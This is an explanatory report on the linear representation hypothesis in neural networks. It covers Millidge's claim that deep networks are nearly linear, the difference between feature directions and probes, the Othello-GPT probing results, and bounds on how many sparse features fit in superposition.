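# Why neural networks may store sparse features along linear directions, and how nearly linear deep networks are

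## What is claimed to be linear in a neural network

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network represents properties of its input, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a photograph, as directions in the space of its internal activity. Researchers rely on it when they detect such a property with a weighted sum, or change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector. The idea predates its current name, since in the word embeddings of the early 2010s, which gave each word a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the current name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists 2 new papers that use it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

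Some researchers hold the broader view that deep networks are almost linear. The best-known statement of this view is *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. "Linear" can mean at least four different things in this claim, and writers often cite evidence for one meaning to support another.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network uses a series of layers to turn one list of numbers (pixels, or codes for pieces of text) into another, such as a score for each possible answer. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers, called weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The list of numbers that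 a layer produces varies with the input. This list is called the activation vector, and it can be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Much of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), assigns each a starting vector, and applies a series of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, work on one token at a time. Every block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

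$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $h'_k$ is the stream just after the attention block of layer $k$ has added its part. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as having a "deeply linear structure", which is easy to over-read. They meant that each block takes its input from the stream through a linear map and that the outputs add up. Each term in the sum can still be a thoroughly nonlinear function of what came before.

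The dot product of an activation vector and a direction vector measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For two vectors of length one, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A feature is a property of the input, with a value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function from texts to numbers, such as whether the text is a question or whether a number should come next. On this definition, a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the structure inside the network. This report uses "feature" for the property and "feature direction" for the vector that is multiplied by the feature's value and added to the activations when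 the feature is present.

Most features are absent from most inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". It is about tennis, mentions two players, and describes a decisive victory and an event in England, but it has nothing to do with cats, algebraic geometry, or nearly anything else a text could be about. Features are called sparse when they are zero on most inputs, so that only a few out of many are active at once.

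Three tools depend on these ideas. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a feature from activation vectors. A steering vector is a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### Four claims

A function $f$ is linear if it satisfies additivity and scaling:

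$$f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y), \qquad f(kx) = k f(x).$$

Tripling a number passes both tests. Squaring fails them, since $(1+1)^2$ is 4 and $1^2+1^2$ is 2. In practice people also allow an added constant, as in $3x+2$. They call a function "nearly linear" if some function of this kind fits it with a small error over the inputs that matter. Whoever makes the claim decides how small the error must be and what to compare it with.

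The strongest claim is that a network's output is linear in its input. For an image classifier, this would mean that adding two photographs pixel by pixel adds their class scores, and that doubling every pixel value doubles every score. The "zero-layer transformer" that Elhage and colleagues analysed in 2021 is linear in this sense. It has one matrix that turns the current token into a vector and another that turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Adding more purely linear layers would not let such a network compute anything new, because a product of matrices is another matrix.

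A second claim holds the input fixed and varies the weights. One of the commenters on Millidge's post offered a neat illustration: $a\sin(x) + b\cos(y)$ is linear in $a$ and $b$ but nonlinear in $x$ and $y$. For a network with weights $\theta$, the claim is that the first-order Taylor expansion around some setting $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta,$$

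stays accurate for changes $\Delta$ as large as the ones that training makes.

The third claim is that a single matrix and constant vector, the same for all ordinary inputs, will turn the activation vector at an earlier layer of a network into a good approximation of the one at a later layer. This can be true merely because the layers in between change the vector very little. For example, if the residual stream has length 10 and the next block adds a vector of length 1, the identity map, which is linear, predicts the next layer's activation vector to within 10 per cent, however nonlinear the block may be.

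The fourth claim, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the network stores features as directions. In the tennis headline, the activation vector would be the tennis direction times the value of the tennis feature, plus the Djokovic direction times the value of the Djokovic feature, and so on. The features themselves need not be simple. Elhage and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vectors is linear.

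### Why none of the four entails another

A very small network can satisfy the fourth claim exactly and violate the other three. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, and let the hidden layer have two units:

$$r_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad r_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The output is $r_1 - 2r_2$, which is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The hidden vector $(r_1, r_2)$ is $(0,0)$ with both inputs off, $(1,0)$ with either one on, and $(2,1)$ with both on. If we assign the direction $(1,0)$ to the feature "at least one input is on" and $(1,1)$ to "both inputs are on", the hidden vector is exactly the sum of the directions of whichever of these features are present.

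But the output is not linear in the input, since each input alone gives 1 and the two together give 0. The hidden layer is not a linear function of the input layer either, or the hidden vector for both inputs would be $(2,0)$. Doubling every weight and constant in the network quadruples the output, whereas it would triple under the first-order expansion.

The first claim can also hold without the rest. For example, a network could take an angle $x$, from 0 up to but not including a full turn, compute $(\cos x, \sin x)$ in its hidden layer, and convert that back to $x$. Its output equals its input, so the network as a whole is linear. But the hidden points lie on a circle, so they are not a fixed vector scaled by $x$, and the step from the hidden layer to the output is nonlinear. Similarly, the two-layer network $w_2 w_1 x$ is linear in $x$ but not in its weights, since doubling both weights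 quadruples the output. Even in networks with no nonlinear functions, the function a network computes does not determine its hidden representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes two-layer linear networks in which different hidden representations produce the same function, and the same representations support different functions.

It is easy to make a network linear in its trained weights without making it linear in other ways. If every layer is frozen except a linear last layer, the output is exactly linear in the trained weights, whatever the frozen layers compute and however they store it.

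The map between two layers can be linear even if neither layer stores a feature along a single direction. This happens with the angle $x$ if one layer contains the point $(\cos x, \sin x)$ and the next contains an unchanged copy. Linear maps between layers also don't make a network linear in its weights. For example, the network $w_2 w_1 x$ has a linear map at every step, but its output depends on the product of its weights. If every step from input to output is exactly linear, the output is linear in the input. This doesn't follow from near-linearity between some pair of middle layers, because the nonlinear computation may happen before or after them, and small errors can accumulate over many layers.

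### Millidge's fifteen pieces of evidence

Millidge published his post in April 2023 and labelled it "pretty speculative". He had come to think networks are "(almost) completely secretly linear inside". If so, he argued, people who found the right directions could amplify, remove or mix whatever a network represents, and perhaps build internal lie detectors. He guessed at some possible causes, including a bias of training towards simple solutions. Most of his case was a list of fifteen observations, which he called circumstantial. They fall roughly into these groups.

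| Claim | Observations in Millidge's list |
|---|---|
| Output linear in the input | None |
| Output nearly linear in the weights | Mixing LoRAs (compact weight changes from fine-tuning); averaging the weights of different image generators; merging models fine-tuned from the same start; averaging checkpoints from one training run; adding task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus starting weights) |
| Later layer nearly linear in an earlier one | The logit lens |
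| Features stored as directions | Directions for "sunglasses" or "long hair" inside image generators; rank-one edits to a model; linear probes; Colin Burns's unsupervised probes for truth; control by adding differences; erasing a concept by deleting a subspace; the steady flow of new linear findings |
| None of the four directly | Linear maps between different models; the success of linear methods in neuroscience |

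A few of these placements are debatable. The logit lens applies a model's final readout to a middle layer, and it works to the extent that the middle layers already use something like the final layer's coordinates. Its success suggests a simple relation between layers, but it is also evidence of readable directions. Millidge described rank-one editing as emphasising a direction in the weights, but it seems to belong with the features. Adding $uv^\top$ to a weight matrix adds the vector $u$ to the layer's output in proportion to the dot product of the layer's input with $v$, so the edit is selective only if the thing to be edited has its own direction $v$. Linear maps between two models would exist even if both stored an angle on a circle.

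The evidence about weights is weaker than it looks, even for the claim about weights, because averaging two models can succeed whenever performance stays good at the midpoint, whether or not the output changes linearly along the way. The evidence for feature directions is more direct, but its last item should count for less because people who search with linear tools will mostly find linear things, a possibility Millidge himself raised.

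### The objection and the reply

One reader of the post asked whether the linear function was supposed to relate activations, weights, changes in weights, or something else. Another thought the claim would be easy to check by taking a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and computing $f(kx) - kf(x)$ and $f(x+y) - f(x) - f(y)$ for a sample of images. If the network is almost linear, both should be small compared with the usual difference between the outputs for two unrelated images. This reader expected the claim to fail and called the circumstantial evidence "a big non sequitur".

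This is a fair test of the first claim, and it takes little compute. Millidge answered that he had never meant the first claim, which he called "clearly false". A footnote to his original post had already conceded that a completely linear network would amount to a compute-heavy linear regression. He had in mind a nonlinear encoder that turns the input into a latent vector $z$, followed by a nonlinear decoder that turns $z$ into the output. The latent space between them was supposed to be linear, so that if you add two latent vectors, or stretch one along some direction, the decoder should produce the matching combination of meaningful features. A commenter in the same discussion gave an example. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives two ghostly images on top of each other, but adding the latent vectors of two objects inside an image generator might give a picture that contains both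 objects. The commenter did not know whether this really happens, but Millidge agreed that it was the kind of linearity he meant.

So his thesis is the fourth claim, and the reply removes about a third of his list. He did maintain that both the weights and the activations reflect the linear latent space, but he gave no argument for that link, and the small networks above show that it does not hold in general. The thesis also risks being empty, because with no limits on the encoder and decoder, one can nearly always put something linear between them. It becomes testable once $z$ is the activation vector at a particular layer and the features are fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues similarly ask for a named model, location, feature and set of inputs.

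Another commenter replied with counter-evidence, including work in which nonlinear methods found parts of a concept's encoding that linear ones miss. Millidge accepted that networks must have some nonlinear representations. His guess, which he called "completely uncalibrated", was that they are probably "90% linear" in how they represent features. Accepting some nonlinear representations rules out the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features have directions, and leaves the weak form, that some do. He did not say what the 90 per cent refers to. It could be the share of features or the share of variation in the activation vectors, and these can differ greatly. For example, a layer might store 90 per cent of its features as directions while the other 10 per cent account for most of the variation.

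## What it means to store a feature linearly

Saying that a network represents 90 per cent of its features linearly requires a rule for deciding which features count as linear. Researchers use different rules, often without stating them, and a feature can meet one rule but not another. Garg and colleagues draw the clearest distinction by splitting the linear representation hypothesis into a claim about what the activation vector consists of and a claim about what a dot product can recover from it.

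### Representation and accessibility

Suppose there are $m$ features, and write $z_i(t)$ for the value of feature $i$ on a text $t$. Let $f(t)$ be the activation vector at some layer, with $d$ entries. Linear representation means that there are fixed vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the feature directions, such that for every text

$$f(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(t)\,a_i = A\,z(t),$$

where the matrix $A$ has the feature directions as its columns. This is a claim about the whole vector. If two texts agree on all $m$ features, their activation vectors must be identical. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so in practice the equation comes with a leftover term.

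Linear accessibility concerns one feature at a time. Feature $i$ is linearly accessible on a set of texts $S$, within an error $\varepsilon$, if there is a probe vector $b_i$ such that

$$|\,b_i\cdot f(t) - z_i(t)\,| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } S.$$

The rest of the activation vector can be anything at all, as long as its dot product with $b_i$ stays small.

Elhage and colleagues treated the two claims as a package in 2022. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, they reasoned, so if a feature has a direction, the neuron can select it in a single step. Substituting the sum for $f(t)$ shows when this works:

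$$b_i\cdot f(t) = z_i(t)\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j(t)\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

The reading is correct if $b_i\cdot a_i$ is 1 and $b_i\cdot a_j$ is 0 for every other feature $j$. Whatever remains of the sum on the right is interference. The products $a_i\cdot a_j$ between feature directions do not appear, so the directions can be far from orthogonal and still allow a perfect reading.

### Two features in two dimensions

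Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for cats and a feature for happiness. Let the cat direction be $(1, 0)$ and the happy direction be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are about 53 degrees apart. The cat probe must be perpendicular to the happy direction, so it is a multiple of $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with the cat direction must be 1, so it is $(1, -0.75)$. The same reasoning gives $(0, 1.25)$ for the happy probe.

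A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 has the activation vector $2(1,0) + (0.6,0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$.

| Vectors used for reading | Cat reading (true value 2) | Happy reading (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The feature directions | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| The probes | 2 | 1 |

A feature's direction and its best probe are therefore different vectors. Adding the cat direction to the activations raises the cat value by 1 and leaves the happy value unchanged, but adding the cat probe raises the cat value by about 1.56 and lowers the happy value by about 0.94. So steering with a trained probe risks changing other features too. The cat probe also magnifies random noise in the activations by a quarter, because its length is 1.25. The closer two feature directions are, the longer their exact probes must be, and the more noise they amplify.

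The gap between direction and probe can be much larger than this. Garg and colleagues start with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors, one per feature, and use each as both the feature's direction and its probe. They then add a large vector, say $10a^*$, to every direction and another, $10b^*$, to every probe, where $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors. The directions now all point almost the same way, as do the probes, with a cosine of about 0.99 between any two directions. Each direction is almost perpendicular to its own probe. The readings remain accurate if the original vectors are close enough to orthogonal, because the added parts contribute almost nothing to any product $b_i\cdot a_j$. The construction needs long vectors, because if directions and probes all have length close to one and the reading error is small, each direction must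 nearly coincide with its probe.

Under the definitions of Garg and colleagues, a feature has both a direction that detects it and a direction that writes it back. This clears up a puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate vector for each of these roles. Researchers had wondered which vector was the feature's true direction.

With a third feature, linear probes can no longer read every feature exactly. Suppose the feature "is a question" has the direction $(0,1)$, which equals $1.25\,(0.6,0.8) - 0.75\,(1,0)$. Any probe that gives 0 for both the cat and happiness directions must then give 0 for the question direction too. Even if a text never has more than one of the three features and values are always 0 or 1, no probe can read the question feature on all such texts with an error below one third. A lookup table can read it without error, since the activation vector can only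 be $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ or $(0,1)$. Here linear representation holds exactly, but accurate reading takes a nonlinear decoder. In large layers with few active features, the errors can be far smaller, although linear reading still needs more dimensions than nonlinear reading.

A feature can also be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. If the activation vector is $(z, z^2)$ for values of $z$ from 0 to 3, the probe $(1,0)$ recovers $z$ exactly. But the points lie on a parabola, so no fixed vector multiplied by $z$ produces them.

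### Whether the network uses the feature

Neither definition involves the network's output. Suppose that everything after our two-dimensional layer depends only on the second coordinate. The cat value can still be read exactly, and adding multiples of $(1,0)$ can set it to anything, but the output doesn't change. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it. A network uses a represented feature if editing the feature's value in the activations changes the output the way an input with the new value would.

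Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change a language model's output, so the experimenter has to predict the new output before running the test. Ideally, the test also checks that unrelated features keep their effects. A model can use a feature without accessing it linearly, because later layers could contain something like the lookup table for the question feature.

Park, Choe and Veitch's influential *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) defines three similar notions using pairs of words that differ in one concept. The subspace notion requires the differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on to be multiples of one shared vector. The measurement notion requires that a linear probe can read the concept, and the intervention notion requires that adding a vector changes it. Roughly, the subspace notion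 corresponds to a feature direction, the measurement notion to a probe vector, and the intervention notion to use if one checks the output.

Park and colleagues bring the notions together by choosing a different inner product, a generalised dot product. The cat and happy features show how such a choice can help. Define the product of $x$ and $y$ as

$$\langle x, y\rangle = x^\top M y, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}.$$

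Under this product the two feature directions are perpendicular, and $M$ turns each direction into its probe. But some such $M$ exists for any two directions that aren't parallel, so orthogonality under a special product is informative only if one fixes the product without looking at the features. Even then it may not be very informative. Lee and colleagues note later work in which random concepts also came out nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in high dimensions generally do.

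Lee and colleagues point out two other limits. The derivation applies only to the last layer, just before the model scores possible next words, but most probing work concerns middle layers. The definitions also need pairs of opposites, but researchers have found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and it's hard to say what the bridge's opposite would be. Lee and colleagues offer their own link between measurement and intervention, which works at any layer. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation vector raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha\|v\|^2$. This holds for any vector $v$, including a random one, so it can't show that a network uses $v$ for anything.

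### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player board game on an 8 by 8 grid, in which each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The model had eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. It was trained only to predict a legal next move and was never shown the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

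Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues drew the natural conclusion that the model's representation of the board had no simple linear form.

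In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to tell whether a disc belonged to the current player or to the opponent. These "mine or yours" probes were right on 90.9 per cent of squares at the earliest layer tested and 99.6 per cent at the best one. Linear probes for black and white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate.

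Given whose turn it is, the black/white and mine/yours descriptions of the board contain the same information, but they are not linearly related. If $r$ is $1$ for my disc and $-1$ for yours, and $s$ is $1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's, then a disc is black when $rs = 1$ and white when $rs = -1$. A probe for black would need a positive weight on $r$ on Black's turns and a negative one on White's, but a linear probe uses the same weights on every turn. It can still find the empty squares, which are about 53 per cent of the total. A probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76 per cent, close to the best result for black and white.

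Whether a feature is linearly accessible therefore depends as much on the choice of data as on the choice of feature. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so the probe for "mine" is also an accurate linear probe for "black". In the same layer, "black" is thus linearly accessible on this half of the positions, but not on the full set.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" vector for that square at every layer and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12. When the edit removed a disc, average errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Because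 the vectors came from probes, side effects like those in the cat example could have spoiled the edits, but they were apparently small.

Other results from Othello models show that a model can rely on a linear feature to varying degrees. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a square, but subtracting it reduced errors only from 1.69 to 0.49. They also found that, from about mid-game, the model often reached the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. The model therefore probably has another way to find legal moves late in the game, even though edits to its board representation still worked in that phase.

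*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could read the board from a one-layer Othello model about as well as from the first layer of deeper models. Editing the representation steered the choice of move in a four-layer model but not in the one-layer model. The board therefore seems to be linearly readable in the one-layer model but not used to choose moves. However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit may have missed the feature's direction.

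Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. The board representation is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but the similarity doesn't show that the models store these features linearly.

### What could refute the hypothesis

Nanda and colleagues recovered a linear account by changing the feature after a linear probe had failed. The change was legitimate because the new feature led to a risky prediction about edits, which came true. Without requiring such a test, anyone can recover a linear account of any network by changing the features. For example, we could give every text its own feature, equal to 1 on that text and 0 on all others, and let the feature direction be that text's activation vector. Then $f(t) = Az(t)$ holds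 exactly in every network, even an untrained one, with one active feature at a time. The claim that a network represents features linearly is therefore informative only if we restrict what may count as a feature.

Accessibility is harder to achieve trivially, because the probe for one text must output nearly 0 on all the others. But if there are fewer texts than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so researchers score probes on texts not used to train them.

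Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the strong and weak forms in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong form covers "all (or the vast majority)" of the features a network uses, so it allows a few exceptions, while the weak form covers "some or many". Smith thought that the evidence for the weak form was good and that the strong form was probably false. He separated both from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. A network could, for instance, devote a direction to something like a program's loop counter, which matches no property of the text.

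One of Smith's reasons for doubt was that a system can have knowledge without storing it as a feature. For example, a chess program may always move its knights correctly without containing anything that represents the rule. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He also conceded, in reply to sceptical readers, that the only uncontroversial claim is that one can often find examples of linear directions, which is slightly weaker than his wording of the weak form.

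A commenter noted that if researchers look for a direction and don't find one, the strong form may be false, or it may be true of features people have no name for. Smith answered that a mechanism that clearly does something but doesn't break down into operations on single directions would be evidence against the strong form. He cited work on language model features that need more than one dimension. This seems right to me only if defenders of the strong form don't redefine "feature" to include such cases, as Smith warned they might.

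Lee and colleagues object that the weak form, by contrast, can't be refuted by any counterexample, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't among the "some". Evidence from one case also doesn't carry over to others. They note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30 per cent in a larger one. "Gender" can mean the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and biased assumptions about nurses in another.

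This is why they tie each claim to one model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. They also require a measure of error and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$ and $y(x)$ the true value of the feature, the claim is that some matrix $W$ and constant vector $c$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W h(x)+c,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

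so that the average loss over the inputs is within the tolerance. They call such a feature "linearly represented", but in the terms of Garg and colleagues this is accessibility. It is also more lenient, since Garg and colleagues limit the error on every text and not just on average. The difference is large for sparse features. If a feature is present in one text out of a thousand, a probe that always answers "absent" is 99.9 per cent accurate and has found nothing.

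Because of this precision, each result covers only one case. A broader claim can still be testable, for example that at least 80 per cent of the features on a list fixed in advance pass the test at a given layer.

### Whose coordinates

One more thing has to stay fixed. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, build networks that are nonlinear in the usual sense and exactly linear in another. Their design, the Linearizer, places a matrix $A$ between two invertible networks:

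$$f(x) = g_y^{-1}\big(A\,g_x(x)\big).$$

They then redefine addition and scaling for the inputs as

$$u \oplus v = g_x^{-1}\big(g_x(u)+g_x(v)\big), \qquad k\odot v = g_x^{-1}\big(k\,g_x(v)\big),$$

and do the same for the outputs with $g_y$. With these operations $f$ passes both tests for linearity, because each $g$ cancels its inverse and only the matrix is left.

Being linear in this sense can mean very little, since even squaring positive numbers qualifies. If both $g$'s are the logarithm and $A$ is multiplication by 2, the function is $e^{2\log x} = x^2$. The new "sum" of two numbers is their ordinary product, and squaring is linear because $(uv)^2 = u^2v^2$.

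The construction is useful when someone designs a network around it. Berman and colleagues trained an image generator whose 100 steps collapse into a single matrix that produces almost the same pictures, though they say the picture quality doesn't yet compete with the best systems. Linearizers cannot represent every function. For example, none can send exactly three inputs to zero, because a matrix sends either one input or infinitely many to zero. But Berman and colleagues prove that some Linearizer fits any finite set of inputs and outputs as closely as one likes, so no finite experiment could refute the claim that a network is linear in some set of coordinates.

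The linear representation hypothesis has to concern the coordinates in which the network computes, where blocks add their outputs to the residual stream and neurons take dot products. The hypothesis still holds after an invertible linear change of these coordinates. If we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix $T$, the feature directions become $Ta_i$, the probes become $(T^{-1})^\top b_i$, and every reading stays the same. The angles between feature directions can change, so whether the directions are near-orthogonal depends on the choice of $T$, but the products $b_i\cdot a_j$, which determine interference, stay the same.

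## How many sparse features fit into near-orthogonal directions

A layer with $d$ dimensions could hold at most $d$ features if every product $b_i\cdot a_j$ between the probe of one feature and the direction of another had to be exactly zero. Elhage and colleagues proposed that layers represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which introduces small errors. This arrangement is called superposition.

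Superposition requires room for many nearly perpendicular directions and a way to read the stored values back. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats these requirements separately. There is plenty of room, so the limit comes from reading the values back. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the number of features that can safely be active at once ranges from about 4 to perhaps a few hundred, depending on the decoder and on whether it must succeed on every input or only on nearly all of them.

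### Room for the directions

Two unit vectors (vectors of length one) are near-orthogonal if their dot product, or overlap, is close to zero. In high dimensions, two random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ are almost always near-orthogonal. We can rotate the space until $u$ is $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which makes their dot product the first entry of $v$. By symmetry, this entry has mean zero, and its square has the same average as the square of every other entry. The $d$ squares add up to 1, so that average is $1/d$, and the dot product has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.71 in the plane, 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions.

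A typical pair is not enough, because a million vectors form about 500 billion pairs and some of these will overlap more than usual. Garg and colleagues bound the largest overlap with a standard argument. They give each vector random entries of $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, so that a dot product is the average of $d$ independent values of $+1$ or $-1$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from zero, gives

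$$\Pr\big(|a_i\cdot a_j| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

The probability that at least one pair exceeds $\mu$ is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs. This step is called the union bound. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\Pr(\text{some pair exceeds } \mu) \le m(m-1)\,e^{-d\mu^2/2} < m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

If the last expression is at most 1, the probability of failure is below 1, so some draw must succeed and a suitable set of vectors exists. Solving for $m$ gives a guaranteed count of

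$$m = e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

The dimension is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the count. For $d = 4096$ the formula gives these numbers:

| Largest overlap allowed | Smallest angle between two directions | Guaranteed number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84° | 28,000 |
| 0.12 | 83° | 2.5 million |
| 0.20 | 78° | $6\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.30 | 73° | $10^{40}$ |

Below an overlap of about 0.09, the formula promises fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions that exist anyway.

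Careful placement can beat random placement only in part. The table of all dot products between $m$ unit vectors is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most $d$. Its eigenvalues add up to $m$ and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $m^2/d$. This is also the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the diagonal leaves

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2 \ge \frac{m(m-d)}{d},$$

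a bound that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace to work by Welch in 1974. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it puts the root-mean-square overlap at 0.0156 or more. Random directions already have that value to three significant figures. A better arrangement can therefore shrink the rare large overlaps but hardly the typical ones.

### What the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma adds

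Writers on superposition often support the exponential count with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about distances between points. Jain (2026) states in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* that any $n$ points can be mapped into a space with on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions so that all distances keep their proportions to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. A random linear map chosen independently of the points does this with positive probability.

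To get near-orthogonal directions from the lemma, start in a space with $m$ dimensions, give each feature its own perpendicular unit vector, and include the origin as an extra point. A dot product can be written in terms of squared distances:

$$u\cdot v = \tfrac12\left(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-\|u-v\|^2\right).$$

If the map changes every squared distance by at most a fraction $\eta$, two perpendicular vectors will have a dot product of at most $2\eta$ after mapping.

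This is no stronger than the direct calculation, but the lemma applies to every set of points. If "cat" and "dog" start 60 degrees apart, the map roughly preserves that angle too. The points can also be whole lists of feature values, one list per text. Texts with different features then stay apart after the map compresses a million values into a few thousand numbers. The information therefore survives for those texts, but this does not yet explain how to read it.

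Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that, for nearly all error levels of interest, some sets of points need this many dimensions, up to a constant factor, even with nonlinear maps. Jain settled the remaining cases by showing that $\log n$ can be replaced with $\log(2+\varepsilon^2 n)$. With a million points and an error of 0.12, this lowers the logarithm from 13.8 to 9.6, which is a modest gain given that the theorem does not specify its constant factor.

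### How interference adds up

If each feature's direction has length one and serves as its own probe, the formula for reading feature $i$ simplifies to

$$a_i\cdot f(t) = z_i(t) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j(t)\,(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

With a million features, the interference sum has 999,999 terms. If all the features were active with value 1 and had random directions, the sum would have a typical size of $\sqrt{m/d}$, or about 16, which is much larger than the value being read. If only 20 features are active, at most 20 terms are nonzero, and the typical size falls to $\sqrt{20/4096}$, or 0.07. Sparsity reduces interference because inactive features add nothing to the activation vector, even though they take up directions.

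How fast interference grows with the number $k$ of active features depends on the signs of the overlaps. In the worst case, every active feature overlaps with the one being read by the maximum $\mu$, all with the same sign, and the error is $k\mu$. With random signs, the terms partly cancel, and the typical error is $\sqrt{k/d}$. This is the main reason the required width grows with $k^2$ in one case and with $k$ in the other. Keeping the error below a fixed tolerance when $k$ doubles takes four times as many dimensions if the error is proportional to $k/\sqrt{d}$, but twice as many if it is proportional to $\sqrt{k/d}$.

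### One linear decoder for every input

The strictest requirement is that one set of probes reads all $m$ features to within $\varepsilon$ on every possible input with at most $k$ active features, whose values may lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. Random directions achieve this if no overlap exceeds $\varepsilon/k$, since $k$ terms of that size add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Putting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ into the union bound gives a sufficient width of about

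$$d = \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

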